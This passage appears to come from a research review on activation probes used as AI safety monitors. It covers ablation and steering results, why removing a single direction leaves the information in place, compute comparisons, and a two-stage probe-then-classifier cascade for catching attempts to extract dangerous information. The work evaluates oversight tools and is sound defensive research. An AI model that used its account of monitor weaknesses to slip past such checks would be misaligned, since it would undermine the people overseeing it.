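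Those figures overstate the contrast. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the rates were 12%, 8.5% and 1%. Some difference was also inevitable, because they picked the shared features partly for their effect on the answer. Of the 90 answers that changed in one run, 86 went from "True" to "False", so the removal made the model say "False" more often rather than making it honest. Still, the results show that a feature's weight in a probe is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

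Researchers can also add the probe's direction to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, adding a direction for social events to one model's activations raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. With Gemma, whose activations predicted events best of the four models, both adding and subtracting the direction reduced social events at high strengths, and the text often broke down. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction to make the looped model answer correctly more often, and none worked consistently. Steering may fail because the layer or strength is wrong, so a failure doesn't prove that the model ignores the information. A success shows that the direction can influence the output, but the model may not rely on it without steering.

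Mishra and colleagues found parts of the model that clearly matter for distraction, but their probe's direction was only loosely related to them. In 20 sets of problems with strong effects, switching off four attention heads (components that move information between tokens) eliminated the drop in confidence, and one head accounted for almost all of the change. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. When they added the probe's direction on problems where confidence had been stable, only 37% of those problems became sensitive, even at twice the probe's usual scale.

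### Why removing one direction is not enough

A common test of use removes the probe's direction from the activations. If *w* is the direction, scaled to length 1, each activation vector *h* becomes

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*

Researchers then check how much worse the model does its task. They often take a large drop as evidence that the model needs the information, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows, because the information is usually still there.

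Suppose a model stores the same bit *y* twice, so that its activations are (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first number. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, *y*). The old probe fails, but a new one can read the bit from the second number. If the model's later layers use the first number, the model fails the task even though the bit is still in its activations. If they use the second, the model's output doesn't change, even though the task still depends on the bit.

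Jiang found this in small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. After Jiang removed one direction, a new probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases. Jiang then kept training new probes and removing their directions until no linear probe beat chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. On two of the tasks, removing one direction had lowered the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%, so the representations had seemed unused. But they were essential in nine of ten combinations of model and task, where removing the whole set eliminated between 78% and 98% of the models' accuracy above chance. Removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 4%.

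The longer procedure has limits too. In most combinations, a probe still beat chance when the removal stopped at 100 directions. In larger pretrained models, removing up to 256 directions brought the probe down to chance in only 4 of 16 cases. The procedure removes only what a linear probe can read, so a nonlinear copy may survive. In one run, the model still solved the task well even though no linear probe could find the answer. The removed directions may also contain other information that the task requires. Jiang's easiest recommendation to follow is to train a new probe after any removal. If the new probe still succeeds, the removal can't show whether the model needed the information.

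### What a loss rules out

When a text-only baseline scores higher than a probe, the probe is the worse detector on that data. If adding the probe's score to the baseline doesn't improve detection, there is also no support on that data for the claim that the probe catches cases the baseline misses. A better probe might still extract the relevant information from the activations, so the loss doesn't show that they lack it.

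A monitor that loses to a text-only baseline can still support one of the four claims that researchers make for monitors, that they need little compute, provided that the baseline needed a lot. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the compute for a linear probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B. They take the model to have 46 layers with 4,096 activation values each and count one multiplication and one addition per value, which gives 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate text reader with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, which is about 21,000 times as many. This comparison excludes the compute needed to produce the activations.

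A low-compute probe doesn't have to be the best detector if it decides which conversations a larger reader sees. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe in Anthropic's system passed on about 5.5% of it. If the second stage were the 4-billion-parameter reader, it would use an average of 0.055 × 8 billion, or 440 million, operations per token, and the probe would add less than a thousandth to that. Almost all the compute therefore depends on how much traffic the first stage passes on, and a text classifier that had to pass on 11% would double it. In this role, a probe and a low-compute text classifier are best compared by how much traffic each has to pass on to catch the same share of attacks.

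The probe may also improve the final decision. On about 7,000 attempts to get dangerous information out of a model, the probe stopped almost as many attacks as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and averaging their scores stopped more than either did alone. A smaller text classifier's scores correlated more closely with the Haiku classifier's than the probe's did, and adding the smaller classifier helped much less. But the smaller classifier was also weaker than the probe, which may explain part of the difference. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

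Losing to a word counter is more serious, because a word counter also needs little compute and works on models whose activations the operator can't access. The operator would then need another reason to prefer the probe, such as better results on unfamiliar data, which McKenzie and colleagues found for high-stakes conversations.

A probe that doesn't improve on the baseline can also be useful because it works earlier. In Kirin, the early probe added nothing measurable to a baseline that used four finished answers to each question, along with their lengths, confidence and agreement. But the probe needed only the first 48 tokens of one answer. An operator who wants to stop a bad attempt early can't use a detector that needs four complete answers.

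### What a tie leaves open

A probe and a text baseline can tie well below the best possible score. In *Computation, Not Memory*, the probes for locked files had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on each class) of 0.79, and the TF-IDF classifier had 0.77. A program that replayed the commands in the transcript got every case right, so the text contained the answer, but neither detector extracted all of it. These results count against using the probe for this job, mostly because a simple program does it perfectly.

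In other cases, the right follow-up depends on why the scores might be level:

| Possible reason for the tie | Test that would decide |
| --- | --- |
| The test is too small to show a difference | More cases, with an interval for the paired difference |
| Both detectors are nearly perfect | Harder cases in which the wording doesn't give the label away |
| They catch different cases | A combined detector, compared with the text baseline at the threshold in use |
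| They respond to the same wording | Edits that change the wording but not the label, and the reverse |
| Any good model represents the label | A probe on another model's activations |

The tie between Mishra and colleagues' probe and output entropy belongs in the first row. If the probe's small lead held up, they would need about 1,400 sets of problems, roughly ten times as many as they had, for the interval to exclude zero. A test of that size may be feasible because their problems come from templates and a program checks the answers.

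In the third row, the gain from adding activations to their combined baseline fell just short of statistical significance. They could run the same larger test there too, which would settle whether the gain is real.

Kirin's tie within questions needs to be tested on pairs in which the correct and incorrect answers come at about the same point, because more of the original pairs would mostly measure again how early each answer comes. If the probe still picked the correct answer in the new pairs and a fine-tuned text model given the same tokens did not, the activations would be providing information about the reasoning that the text model had failed to extract. If both fell to chance, timing would be enough to explain the original result, and an operator could get the same warning from the text.
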